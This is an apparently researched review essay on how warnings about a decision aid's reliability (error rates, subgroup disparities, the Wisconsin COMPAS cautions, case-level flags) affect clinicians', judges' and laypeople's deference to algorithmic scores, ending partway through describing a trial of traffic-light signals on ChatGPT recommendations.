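The evidence is mixed on whether people respond differently to an automated aid when they are told its error rate rather than its accuracy. Lacson and colleagues (2005) had people search for a signal letter among other letters with the help of an automated aid. According to Vicente and Matute, participants used the aid differently depending on whether the researchers described it as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020 and 2023) used the Desert Survival Problem, an exercise in which people decide which items would be most useful after an accident in the desert. Participants who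 read either that the AI had a 20% error rate or that it had 80% accuracy trusted it less, and accepted fewer of its suggestions, than participants who read no figure, and it made no difference which of the two wordings they read.

The data from the tissue task fit Kim and Song's result more closely than the claim that "20% wrong" is the better wording. In both cases, giving any figure seems to matter more than how it is phrased. But a fall in overall acceptance does not show whether people rejected the bad suggestions or the good ones.

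Vered and colleagues explained an AI's limitations and likely sources of error to participants and told them they could change or contradict its advice, but the participants still followed its incorrect recommendations. Vicente and Matute also cite Kupfer and colleagues (2023), who studied AI-based personnel selection, among the evidence that information about errors may lead people to check more without clearly improving their decisions. Reliability warnings are meant to prompt this checking, but the finding suggests that some people look at the evidence again and still side with the system.

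Encouraging general scepticism may not work on doctors either. In a pilot study of AI suggestions in mammography, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) tried to shape radiologists' attitudes to the AI beforehand. Vicente and Matute cite the study as an example of how encouraging a negative attitude has not consistently stopped people from accepting incorrect advice.

Seeing an AI fail may persuade people more than reading that it can. In some experiments, participants who saw its errors at the very beginning followed it less afterwards, which is why the tissue task's designers delayed the errors. But people who have seen an algorithm err sometimes avoid it even when it would serve them better than their own judgement. Explicit warnings carry the same risk. Gaba and colleagues (2024) found that a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair, and that the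 warning could affect trust more than the model's demonstrated performance did.

### When a reliability figure raises trust

Publishing a score's error rate may make a hospital's doctors trust the score more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. It reports that sharing the AI's performance metrics increased trust, but that an educational intervention had no effect on it.

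The evidence on metrics comes from Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents. Each participant looked at up to 25 brain scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their answer.

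The neurosurgeons rated their trust in the AI before they knew anything about it, after seeing its performance metrics on a set of test scans, and after using it. The AI had classified about 91% of the test scans correctly. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust among the 29 who completed the survey rose from 5.3 to 6.7 after they saw the metrics, and was 6.6 after they used the AI. Their willingness to use the AI in practice rose from 4.1 to 5.1 after they saw the metrics. It then fell to 4.6, which was not significantly different from either earlier rating.

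The study compared the same people before and after they saw the metrics, with no group that went without them. Some of the rise may come from learning anything at all about the system, or from answering the same question again. The starting point also matters, because a rating of 5 meant neither trust nor distrust, a natural answer about an AI one has never seen, and an accuracy above 90% was good news.

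An accuracy figure probably raises or lowers trust depending on what the reader expected. Someone who assumes an AI is nearly perfect will be disappointed to learn that it is right 80% of the time, while a doctor who expected little may be impressed. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people often regarded 80% as high accuracy. Different expectations could explain why Kim and Song's participants lost trust after reading a figure while the neurosurgeons gained it, although the tasks and figures also differed.

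A hospital can influence doctors even more by choosing which measure to report than by choosing whether to say how often a score is right or how often it is wrong. For the second version of Epic's sepsis model, it could truthfully report an AUC of up to 0.92 or say that most alerts are false. If it discloses only the AUC, a doctor may well become more inclined to defer to the model.

More trust is not necessarily bad. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's answer, close to the AI's own 88% on these scans. In the counts published by Jin and colleagues, the neurosurgeons' first answer differed from the AI's in 144 of 759 decisions. They switched to the AI's answer in 36 of the 94 decisions where it was right (38%) and in 8 of the 50 where it was wrong (16%).

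Participants followed the AI more readily when it was right than when it was wrong, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Yet they were right in only 78 of the 144 disagreements, and would have been right in 94 if they had always followed the AI. A warning that made them more reluctant to switch to its answer could easily have led to fewer correct diagnoses. Because everyone saw the metrics, the study cannot show whether the rise in trust changed how often they switched.

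In almost all the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed that measured clinicians' attitudes to AI beforehand, those attitudes predicted how readily the clinicians accepted its recommendations. This gives some reason to expect that a warning that changes a clinician's opinion of a score might also change how readily they defer to it. But a long-standing attitude differs from a change of opinion after reading a number, and sceptical clinicians may differ from trusting ones in other ways, such as experience.

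A performance figure can affect how a doctor reads a particular result. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, a qualitative study, a doctor recalled being told in a briefing that the tool's sensitivity was quite high, meaning that it missed few abnormal X-rays. This gave her "mental reassurance" that an X-ray was most likely normal when the AI reported it as normal. Her reasoning is sound as long as the figure holds for her patients. A doctor at Michigan who reasoned the same way from Epic's original claims about its first sepsis model would have been falsely reassured.

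## Warnings that a score is less reliable for some patients

A warning that a score is less reliable for one group of patients lets a doctor keep relying on the score for everyone else, but she still has to work out how to read it differently for patients in that group.

### What a correct response looks like

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a condition, and a score sorts patients into high and low risk. The score's specificity, the share of patients without the condition who get a low score, is 90% in both group A and group B. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition who get a high score, is 80% in group A but only 50% in group B.

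Out of 1,000 patients in group A, 100 have the condition. Of these, 20 get a low score, as do 810 of the 900 healthy patients, so the risk after a low score is 20 in 830, or 2.4%. In group B, 810 of the 900 healthy patients also get a low score, but so do 50 of the 100 patients with the condition, so the risk is 50 in 860, or 5.8%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the score | 10% | 10% |
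| Risk after a low score | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Risk after a high score | 47% | 36% |
| Patients sorted correctly | 89% | 86% |

A doctor who knows about the disparity should find a low score much less reassuring in group B and a high score somewhat less alarming. She could not work out either correction from the warning "this score may be biased".

The correction can change which patients a clinician tests. If she orders a blood test whenever the risk is above 5%, she should test only the patients with high scores in group A, but everyone in group B. At that threshold, the warning changes her decision only for patients with low scores, and no alert appears for them.

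Ignoring the score in group B would be a mistake. The doctor would estimate every patient's risk at 10%, which is 4 percentage points too high after a low score and 26 too low after a high one. This would do the most harm to the 50 in every 1,000 group B patients who have the condition and a high score, even though the warning is meant to protect their group.

The measure a warning reports also matters, because overall accuracy can hide low sensitivity. The two groups differ by 30 points in sensitivity but by only 3 in overall accuracy, because most patients are healthy and the score is equally accurate for healthy patients in both groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a real case in which an image-reading model had an accuracy of 89% but a sensitivity of about 10% among men with a high body mass index.

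Some flaws call for a different correction. Doctors use readings from a pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen, in a similar way to risk scores. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* reports that five models read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin at the same true oxygen level. The devices therefore miss more cases of low oxygen in patients with darker skin and raise fewer false alarms. For these patients, a normal reading should reassure the doctor less, as in group B, but a low reading should alarm her more. The care-management algorithm that predicted costs similarly understated illness in Black patients.

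*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for trainee doctors, reports that among patients with oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. These figures give both the direction and the size of the oximeter's error, so a trainee can use them at the bedside. No study seems to have measured whether doctors act differently after such a warning.

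*One Size Fits None* (2025) compares how models perform across groups of patients and argues that these comparisons can help clinicians decide when to override or ignore a model. That prediction needs to be tested with clinicians.

### Physicians told that a model had not learned from similar patients

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) came closest to such a test in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. They asked 32 physicians at two academic institutions to choose treatments for invented patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Sixteen were residents in internal medicine, 13 fellows training in blood and cancer medicine, and three fully trained specialists. None was over 40. The physicians rated their comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5.

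All 12 scenarios described a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed myeloma. They differed in how well he could look after himself, whether he had kidney disease or lung disease, and whether his cancer had high-risk genetics. The physicians chose between "treatment red" and "treatment blue", neutral names that kept their opinions of real drugs out of the decision. They received the information in a fixed order of steps, or tiers:

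1. The results of a simulated randomised trial. Patients on red always lived longer without their cancer progressing, and side effects were similar. A banner showed whether this patient would have qualified for the trial.
2. A simulated machine-learning model's predictions of survival and side effects for this patient.
3. A notice about the model, covering whether its training data had included similar patients and how well it had performed on data from other institutions.
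4. In three scenarios only, the result of a further test of the model.

At each tier the physicians chose a treatment again and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. From the second tier on, they also rated the model's reliability.

In scenarios I to L, the patient had kidney disease and was too ill to qualify for the trial. The notice said that the model had not been trained on similar patients. This resembles a disparity warning, but it describes a gap in the data rather than a measured error, so it doesn't show whether to adjust the prediction up or down. A physician who fully accepted the notice would discard the prediction and return to her choice from the first tier.

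| Scenario | Model's prediction | Chose red: trial only | Chose red: with model | Chose red: after notice | Changed after notice | Confidence before and after notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Better survival with red, similar side effects | 27 | 29 | 24 | 7 | 6.6, 5.9 |
| J | Better survival with red, worse side effects with blue | 21 | 28 | 22 | 6 | 7.3, 5.5 |
| K | No survival benefit with red, similar side effects | 25 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6.4, 5.5 |
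| L | No survival benefit with red, worse side effects with blue | 21 | 27 | 18 | 9 | 6.8, 5.5 |

Scenario K shows the strongest deference. After seeing the model's prediction, 23 physicians switched from red to blue, the treatment it favoured. Only three physicians changed their choice after the notice, and the totals imply that two went back to red and one moved to blue. Yet the physicians had clearly taken in the notice, because their confidence fell by almost a point and their average rating of the model's reliability fell from 5.6 to 4.8.

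Scenario G described the same patient without kidney disease, with a notice that the model had been trained on similar patients. Physicians' ratings of the model's reliability rose from 5.7 to 6.5, and two physicians changed treatment. The two notices shifted physicians' opinions of the model in opposite directions but had almost no effect on their prescriptions.

The results differed in the other scenarios. In J, seven physicians moved to red after seeing the model's prediction and six moved to blue after the notice, which almost restored the original split. In L, nine physicians left red after the notice, and blue ended up with more support than before anyone saw the prediction. These nine may have discarded the model's forecast of side effects while keeping its forecast of survival, but the experiment did not test this.

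Scenario I had the oddest result. The trial and the model both favoured red, but after the notice six physicians switched to blue and one switched to red. The six who switched to blue deferred less to the model, but chose a treatment that the trial didn't support either.

Adding up the published counts gives a fairer picture than scenario K alone. The physicians changed 25 of 128 choices (20%) after reading that the model had not been trained on similar patients, and 15 of 256 (6%) after reading that it had. The warning therefore probably affected some decisions, although the patients in the two sets of scenarios also differed. In scenarios J and L, the shift in treatment was statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.041 and P = 0.008), but neither result remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

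### Why so few physicians changed course in scenario K

Below the warning about training data, the notice listed the model's scores on two measures of accuracy, 0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Those scores came from myeloma patients at several institutions and might not hold for a kind of patient missing from the training data. But a physician could easily think they offset the warning, and at least one did. In an interview afterwards, he called the information about training data "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance". He added that the disclosure's honesty gave him more confidence in the model.

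He was one of six physicians who volunteered to work through scenario K aloud with a researcher present. All six favoured the model's treatment before they read the notice, and four went back to red afterwards. In the survey, only three of the 32 respondents had ended on red. Hussain and colleagues suspect that the physicians behaved differently because someone was watching. Having to explain a choice may also make physicians use a warning they would otherwise read and ignore, but six volunteers are too few to test either explanation.

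Poor understanding is another possible cause, but the evidence for it is about a different message. In the fourth tier, physicians read that the researchers had used the model to try to reproduce the trial's result in the records of comparable patients. They gave ratings for a successful attempt and, in two of the three scenarios, for a failed one. At the end of the study, 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe this procedure.

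Hussain and colleagues conclude that most physicians could not explain the validation they had just used to adjust their ratings. This fairly describes the fourth tier. In scenario E, news of a failed validation attempt cut average confidence from 7.2 to 5.8, though the number of physicians choosing red only fell from 27 to 26. But the validation procedure was technical, and the physicians rated their comfort with causal inference, the field it comes from, at 2.1 out of 5. A statement that the model had not been trained on similar patients is much easier to follow, and the study did not ask physicians to explain that statement.

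The order of the tiers may also have weakened the notice. Physicians had already chosen a treatment twice before they read it, and some may have wanted to stay consistent. They might have given the prediction less weight if they had learned about the gap in the training data first. The display also labelled the trial "population level" and the model "patient level", which could have made the model seem more relevant to the patient.

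No group answered a third time without any notice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from ordinary second thoughts. The 6% rate of change after a reassuring notice suggests that second thoughts were rare. But the reassurance may itself have kept people from changing their answers, so the rate without any notice could be higher than 6%.

A bigger difficulty is that scenario K has no right answer, so the experiment could measure deference but not whether it was appropriate. The trial had excluded patients as unwell as this one, so physicians who gave up on the model had to rely on evidence that did not fit this patient either. They also had to choose red or blue, although on a ward they could have asked a colleague or waited. The 29 physicians who ended on blue may have deferred too much, or they may have judged that a doubtful prediction about this patient was better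 than a trial of healthier ones.

### Laypeople told that a model was biased against women

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested a warning that named the disadvantaged group and gave the size of the gap. They recruited 350 laypeople in the United States online to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. For each applicant, participants saw a prediction from a model that was about 65% accurate.

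The researchers had trained the model to be biased against women. It used the applicant's gender directly for some participants, and for the others it used the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

Each participant judged ten applicants, read a disclosure, and then judged ten more. In each batch, the model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The disclosure gave these rates and explained that they broke the "80% rule", a standard from US discrimination law under which the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's.

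About half the participants in the university version also saw a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The other half read only that a system can discriminate through indirect features, with postcode and race as the example.

Of the 350 participants, 206 saw every prediction explained with a bar chart showing how much each feature counted for or against the applicant. The table compares the second batch with the first. Decisions count as fairer if the acceptance rates for women and men moved significantly closer together.

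| Bias through | Disclosure | Explanations shown | Saw the model as less fair | Made fairer decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Bias | No | No | No |
| Gender | Bias | Yes | No | No |
| University | Bias | No | No | No |
| University | Bias and college chart | No | Yes | No |
| University | Bias | Yes | Yes, on one of two measures | Yes |
| University | Bias and college chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

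Without explanations, disclosing the bias alone had no significant effect on participants' views of the model or their decisions. Participants who also saw the college chart came to regard the model as unfair, but their decisions were no fairer. Similarly, the physicians in scenario K lost faith in the model but still followed its treatment recommendation. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants knew about the bias but could not tell which individual predictions it had distorted. A doctor who knows only that a score "may be biased" also cannot tell which patients' scores are affected.

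Most of the improvement in the last two rows is recovery from an earlier loss of fairness. In the first batch, participants with explanations had made less fair decisions than participants without them, apparently because the bar charts made the model's predictions about women look reasonable. The disclosure largely reversed that loss. Participants who had both explanations and a disclosure made no fairer decisions than participants who had neither.

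When the model used gender directly and participants saw explanations, the disclosure led them to accept more women. But they also accepted slightly more men, so the gap between women and men did not narrow significantly. Before the disclosure, participants who saw no explanation rarely mentioned gender in their written reasons.

Everyone read at least the disclosure of bias, so no group's second batch could show the effect of practice alone. A few participants trusted the model despite the disclosure. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

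In this task, that participant had a point. The researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid less often, to simulate historical discrimination. Overriding the model in women's favour therefore reduced accuracy, by about one percentage point in the university version with explanations and the full disclosure. By contrast, a doctor who responds correctly to the warning becomes more accurate for patients in group B. The loan experiment is useful evidence on whether people act on a disclosed bias, but its measure of fairness does not apply to diagnosis, where the goal is to find the patients who are ill, not to flag equal shares of each group.

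### Effects on patients the warning does not name

A warning that a score is less reliable for one group of patients may also change how doctors treat other patients. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested descriptions of where an AI tends to fail, in tasks that need no medical training, such as identifying birds. People who read the descriptions were more accurate overall, partly because they overrode the AI in the cases described, though this effect was inconsistent. In the bird task, they corrected failures that most people without the descriptions had missed, but in a task involving reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference in the cases they covered.

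The rest of the gain came from cases that no description covered, where participants relied on the AI more, apparently because they now knew where its errors were. That is sensible if the list of failures is complete. For a clinical score it often won't be, since researchers can report a disparity only for groups they have examined. A hospital that warns its doctors about one group may lead them to defer more to the score for another group in which nobody has checked it.

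### No trial of a racial disparity warning on clinicians

No randomised trial appears to have tested whether clinicians follow a score less when told that it works less well for patients of a particular race. There is probably no such trial for sex either, though this is less certain.

Several related experiments varied something other than whether clinicians saw such a warning. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* gave clinicians racially biased advice and varied its phrasing. The experiment described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* randomized whether clinicians saw an explanation of the AI's output. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The patient was either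 a white man or a Black woman, and the experiment did not vary what the physicians knew about the tool.

Asking clinicians what they would do is a poor substitute for observing their decisions. *Nteasee* (2024), a study of AI for health in Africa, asked clinicians to imagine using American diagnostic software with several known limits, including worse performance for African-Americans, and to rate from 1 to 10 how far they could rely on it. In scenario K, physicians' ratings of the model fell while their treatments stayed the same, so such ratings may be a poor guide to decisions. Disparity warnings like the one in *Nteasee* can also be hard to apply. A clinician in Africa has to decide whether a finding about African-Americans holds for her own patients, which depends on why the software fails.

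For some widely used scores, there is not yet enough evidence to write an informative warning about differences in reliability between groups of patients. NarxCare, a commercial product built into US prescription-monitoring programmes, gives doctors a score for a patient's risk of opioid overdose. According to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, 44 of the 54 programmes reportedly used NarxCare in 2023, but nobody had analysed how the score performs in different groups of patients or evaluated its effects on their health. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* also calls the clinical impact of such tools unclear.

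In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt NarxCare-style models from the technical specifications and ran them on prescription and insurance records. Depending on the model, between 1% and 32% of the patients flagged were true cases, compared with a reported benchmark of 75%. The rebuilt models may differ from the product. Even if they do not, these figures would support a general warning about the score's reliability, but not a warning that it is less reliable for some patients, because they do not compare groups of patients.

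Some hospitals have replaced race-adjusted equations instead of warning clinicians about them. Doctors estimate kidney function with an equation that used to include an adjustment for Black patients. Stanford Health Care switched to a version without race on 1 December 2021. Stanford FSI's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* reports that referrals and visits to kidney specialists did not change after the switch, either overall or among Black patients. The researchers think that income, insurance, housing and similar conditions contribute more to inequality in kidney care than the equation does. If so, a warning beside the old estimate would probably not have changed referrals either.

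## The court-ordered warning on criminal risk scores

Researchers have tested a racial disparity warning on laypeople, using a court's wording. Since 2016, Wisconsin judges who see a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, must also see written cautions about it, including one about minority defendants. A judge with a COMPAS score is in much the same position as a doctor with a sepsis score. Both make the decision themselves, cannot see how the software calculated the score, and encounter its errors one case at a time.

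### What the court ordered

The cautions come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The judge received a presentence report on Loomis's background that included three COMPAS scores, each from 1 to 10. All three put Loomis at high risk, and the judge cited them among his reasons for ruling out probation.

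Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the developer, Northpointe, treats its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the score. They may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and five cautions.

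| Caution, in brief | Which way should a judge adjust the score? |
|---|---|
| The developer does not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores | No indication |
| Scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual | No indication |
| Some studies question whether scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk | Perhaps down for minority offenders, by an unstated amount |
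| Nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and it needs constant monitoring | No indication |
| The tool was meant for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | No indication |

The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, and asked for regular updates as new data appeared. It also quoted guidance from the state's corrections department, which expects staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases and encourages them to override it when they do. Few warnings include an expected override rate. Because the rate doesn't specify which cases to override, staff could meet it by overriding the wrong ones.

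Even the caution about minority offenders does not specify how to correct their scores. The court cited a ProPublica analysis, which found that COMPAS falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Such a gap can arise even when a high score means the same risk in both groups. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with high scores and 30% of people with low scores reoffend, but half of group A and only a quarter of group B have high scores. If each group has 1,000 people, 200 of the 550 in group A who do not reoffend (36%) have high scores, compared with 100 of 625 (16%) in group B.

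A judge who marked down group A's scores in this example would make her predictions worse, although she might still object to the unequal burden of false labels. If the scores instead overstated group A's risk at each level, marking them down would be correct, but she cannot tell from the caution which situation she is in.

### Early doubts about the cautions

Danielle Citron, a law professor, doubted from the start that warnings would be enough. She argued that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction, according to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016). EPIC is a privacy organisation unconnected to the maker of the sepsis model. Katherine Freeman objected in a law journal that the court had offered only "a series of warning labels".

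The sentencing judge had not seen the cautions when he sentenced Loomis. He later said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises the court for responding to its worries by appealing to judges' discretion rather than reducing the harm. The judge's assurance is weak evidence that COMPAS did not affect the sentence. People tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them, according to earlier research cited in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), and the general practitioners who claimed to ignore an algorithm they disagreed with may have made the same mistake.

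Two justices who agreed with the result wanted to go further. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. A judge can follow that rule only if she notices her own deference. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they used it, which would make them work with the warning instead of just receiving it. The physicians who talked through the myeloma case aloud changed course more often than those who answered a survey, which slightly supports her idea.

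### People with jury experience decide on bail

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's solution on 878 laypeople in the United States who had jury experience. Participants judged 50 past cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. They estimated the chance of reoffending, stated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail. In the main version, they made one decision on their own before seeing the machine's prediction.

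The court's warnings changed participants' estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises several variations of the experiment that the researchers ran afterwards.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Warning in plain language | Essentially the same as with the court's wording |
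| Added information about the machine's low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| Machine's prediction shown before any first decision | Bail decisions still unaffected |
| More cases of violent crime | No change |
| Feedback, and payment for correct answers | A small effect, weakly significant |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, but mainly where it was closer to the truth |

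A warning can change participants' risk estimates without changing their decisions if few estimates are near the threshold for refusing bail. Suppose a participant refuses bail when she puts the risk above 50%. If a warning lowers her estimate from 75% to 65%, she will still refuse bail. Bail decisions also depend on how much risk justifies jailing someone, which people disagree about. Participants may have settled that question from the charge and the criminal record, in which case the score would have had little influence on their decisions.

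In the other versions, a plain-language warning did no better, so the court's legal phrasing was probably not why the warning failed. The warning also failed when participants had given no earlier answer, so a wish to stay consistent with one cannot explain the result, though it may have held back some physicians in the myeloma study.

### Less deference in the wrong cases

The version with graphical warnings is the most troubling for anyone who designs a warning because, although it reduced deference, participants turned away from the advice more when it was close to the truth than when it was far off.

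In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, with the score right in 70, the clinician made 66 correct decisions without a warning. If a warning cut how often she followed the score from 90% to 60% where it is right, but only to 80% where it is wrong, she would make 42 + 6 = 48. That is worse even than the 54 she would make if the warning cut her following to 60% everywhere. (These percentages are invented, and the jury-experience study does not imply a loss of this size.)

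One possible explanation for this pattern is that a vivid warning makes people especially suspicious of extreme predictions, which are usually the most informative. If the scores are well calibrated, a prediction of 90% misses the outcome by 10 points nine times out of ten and by 90 points the other time, for an average of 18. A prediction of 50% always misses by 50. People who discount extreme scores more than moderate ones will therefore tend to reject the advice closest to the truth. Being unable to tell good advice from bad would not by itself produce this pattern, because people should then turn away from both about equally.

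Feedback could add to this, because a confident prediction that fails is easier to remember than a cautious one. Both explanations are conjecture. The graphical warnings also came with feedback and payment, so the result applies to the combination, and a striking warning alone might have a different effect.

### Online workers and a one-sentence disclaimer

Another experiment tested only the caution about minority offenders. The researchers paid 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 40 real defendants from Broward County in Florida. A short paragraph gave each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal history. One group of 75 saw only this paragraph, a second also saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with the court's caution about minority offenders below it. The workers rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether he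 or she would commit another crime within two years. They earned a bonus if more than 65% of their predictions were correct.

| | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and disclaimer | 53.5% |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% |

The disclaimer made no significant difference to accuracy (P = 0.149). A rough calculation from that P value puts its true effect between 1 point of harm and 6 points of benefit. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the disclaimer, though the researchers had not asked about it.

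These results are weak evidence about deference, because the researchers reported accuracy and not how often each group followed the score. They also combined the results for Black and white defendants. The disclaimer seems to give participants a reason to lower their estimates for Black defendants. Doing so could have made them more accurate for some defendants and less accurate for others, and the combined figure would not show the change.

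Ignoring COMPAS was not a good strategy in this task either, because participants who copied it would have got 65% right, about 14 points more than the group that saw the score without a disclaimer. The value of scepticism in a real court depends on the judge as well as the tool. Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions.

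In a follow-up, the researchers showed one group each defendant's real COMPAS score lowered by 3 points and another group the same score raised by 3, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average and the second at 5.96, a difference of 2.08 points. The two versions of a score differed by at most 6 points, so at least a third of that difference carried over into people's own ratings. The researchers estimated that 57% carried over, averaged across defendants.

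They call this anchoring, but it could just as well be trust. The participants believed the COMPAS scores were genuine, so it was reasonable to give the scores some weight. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) found a clearer case of anchoring when they had judges throw a pair of loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Judges who threw a low number gave an average sentence of five months, compared with eight months for those who threw a high number. A warning about a score's accuracy could not remove an effect like that, since nobody believes dice can indicate the right sentence. The follow-up with altered COMPAS scores included no disclaimer, so it is unknown whether one would have weakened the scores' influence.

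### From jurors to clinicians

Neither sample consisted of judges or clinicians. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that participants recruited online differ from experts partly because they make predictions without having to make real decisions, but argues that such studies can still reveal general patterns. Castillo, Tolan and colleagues found that a risk tool improved the predictions of professionals and non-experts alike, and that the professionals performed better overall. A doctor who is more accurate to begin with has better judgment of her own to rely on when a warning gives her reason to doubt a score.

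It is less clear that expertise protects against anchoring. In a 1987 experiment, false asking prices moved estate agents' valuations of a house by 41% of the difference between the high and low prices, compared with 48% for business students. Expertise also doesn't guarantee that people will use the information they are shown. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, judges who already worked with a pretrial risk score were also shown how the score would have differed if the facts of the case had been different. They largely ignored this information once they understood that it was hypothetical. The information was an explanation rather than a warning, but the result is still relevant because the judges were practising professionals who understood what they were shown.

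The clinician's biggest advantage over participants in the COMPAS experiments is that she can look for more evidence. A participant who doubts a COMPAS score has only a short profile to go on, while a doctor who doubts her surgical patient's sepsis score can examine him again, order a blood test or come back in an hour. A warning that prompted her to do any of these could help the patient even if it didn't change her first decision. Neither COMPAS experiment let participants respond this way. However, *Man and machine* points out that laboratory participants receive information that is relevant and consistent from case to case. Patient records are often neither, so a warning on a ward has more competition for the clinician's attention.

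Still, the use of lay participants cannot fully explain why the court's cautions failed. Most physicians in the myeloma study's scenario K also kept to the model's treatment after a warning, though more of them departed from it in two other scenarios. Hospitals also have little reason to assume that clearer wording alone would make a warning change treatment.

A trial with working professionals is feasible. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge saw a pretrial risk score in real bail hearings. Testing the effect of a warning would take one more group of cases, in which the judge saw the score with a warning attached.

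## Signals and explanations attached to the individual case

After a general warning about a risk score, the doctor still has to work out which patients' scores are wrong. A case-level signal marks one patient's score as doubtful, which gives the doctor a reason to question that score but not the others.

### What a signal can add to a general warning

In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, the score was right in 70, and a general warning cut the clinician's correct decisions from 66 to 54. Suppose the hospital flags doubtful outputs instead. It flags 20 of the 30 wrong outputs and, by mistake, 10 of the 70 right ones. The clinician follows flagged outputs 30% of the time and the rest 90% of the time, which was her rate without a warning.

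| Situation | Correct where the score is right | Correct where the score is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Flags on 20 wrong and 10 right outputs | 57 | 15 | 72 |
| Flags on 20 wrong and 30 right outputs | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Both sets of flags catch two thirds of the errors, but only with the better set does she beat the 70 she would get by always following the score. With the worse set she does less well than with no flags. Flags help her only if more than half of the flagged outputs are wrong. A hospital therefore needs developers to report that share as well as how many errors a signal catches.

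The break-even point assumes that the clinician responds to a flag by going back to her own answer. If she instead examines the patient again or repeats a blood test, a less precise signal can still be useful, because a false flag then takes some of her time but doesn't make her abandon a correct decision.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in a randomised trial of 72 physicians, posted as a preprint in June 2026. In their earlier trial, planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. All participants in the new trial had been trained in using language models. According to the registry entry, physicians registered in Pakistan needed at least ten hours of instruction to qualify, including practice in evaluating a model's output.

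The physicians were to work through six written cases in a supervised session of about 75 minutes. For each case, they could open a panel with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers generated the recommendations in advance so that prompting skill would make no difference, and planted clinically significant errors in three of the six.

The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw what the researchers call a nudge. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, and each recommendation below it had a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light.

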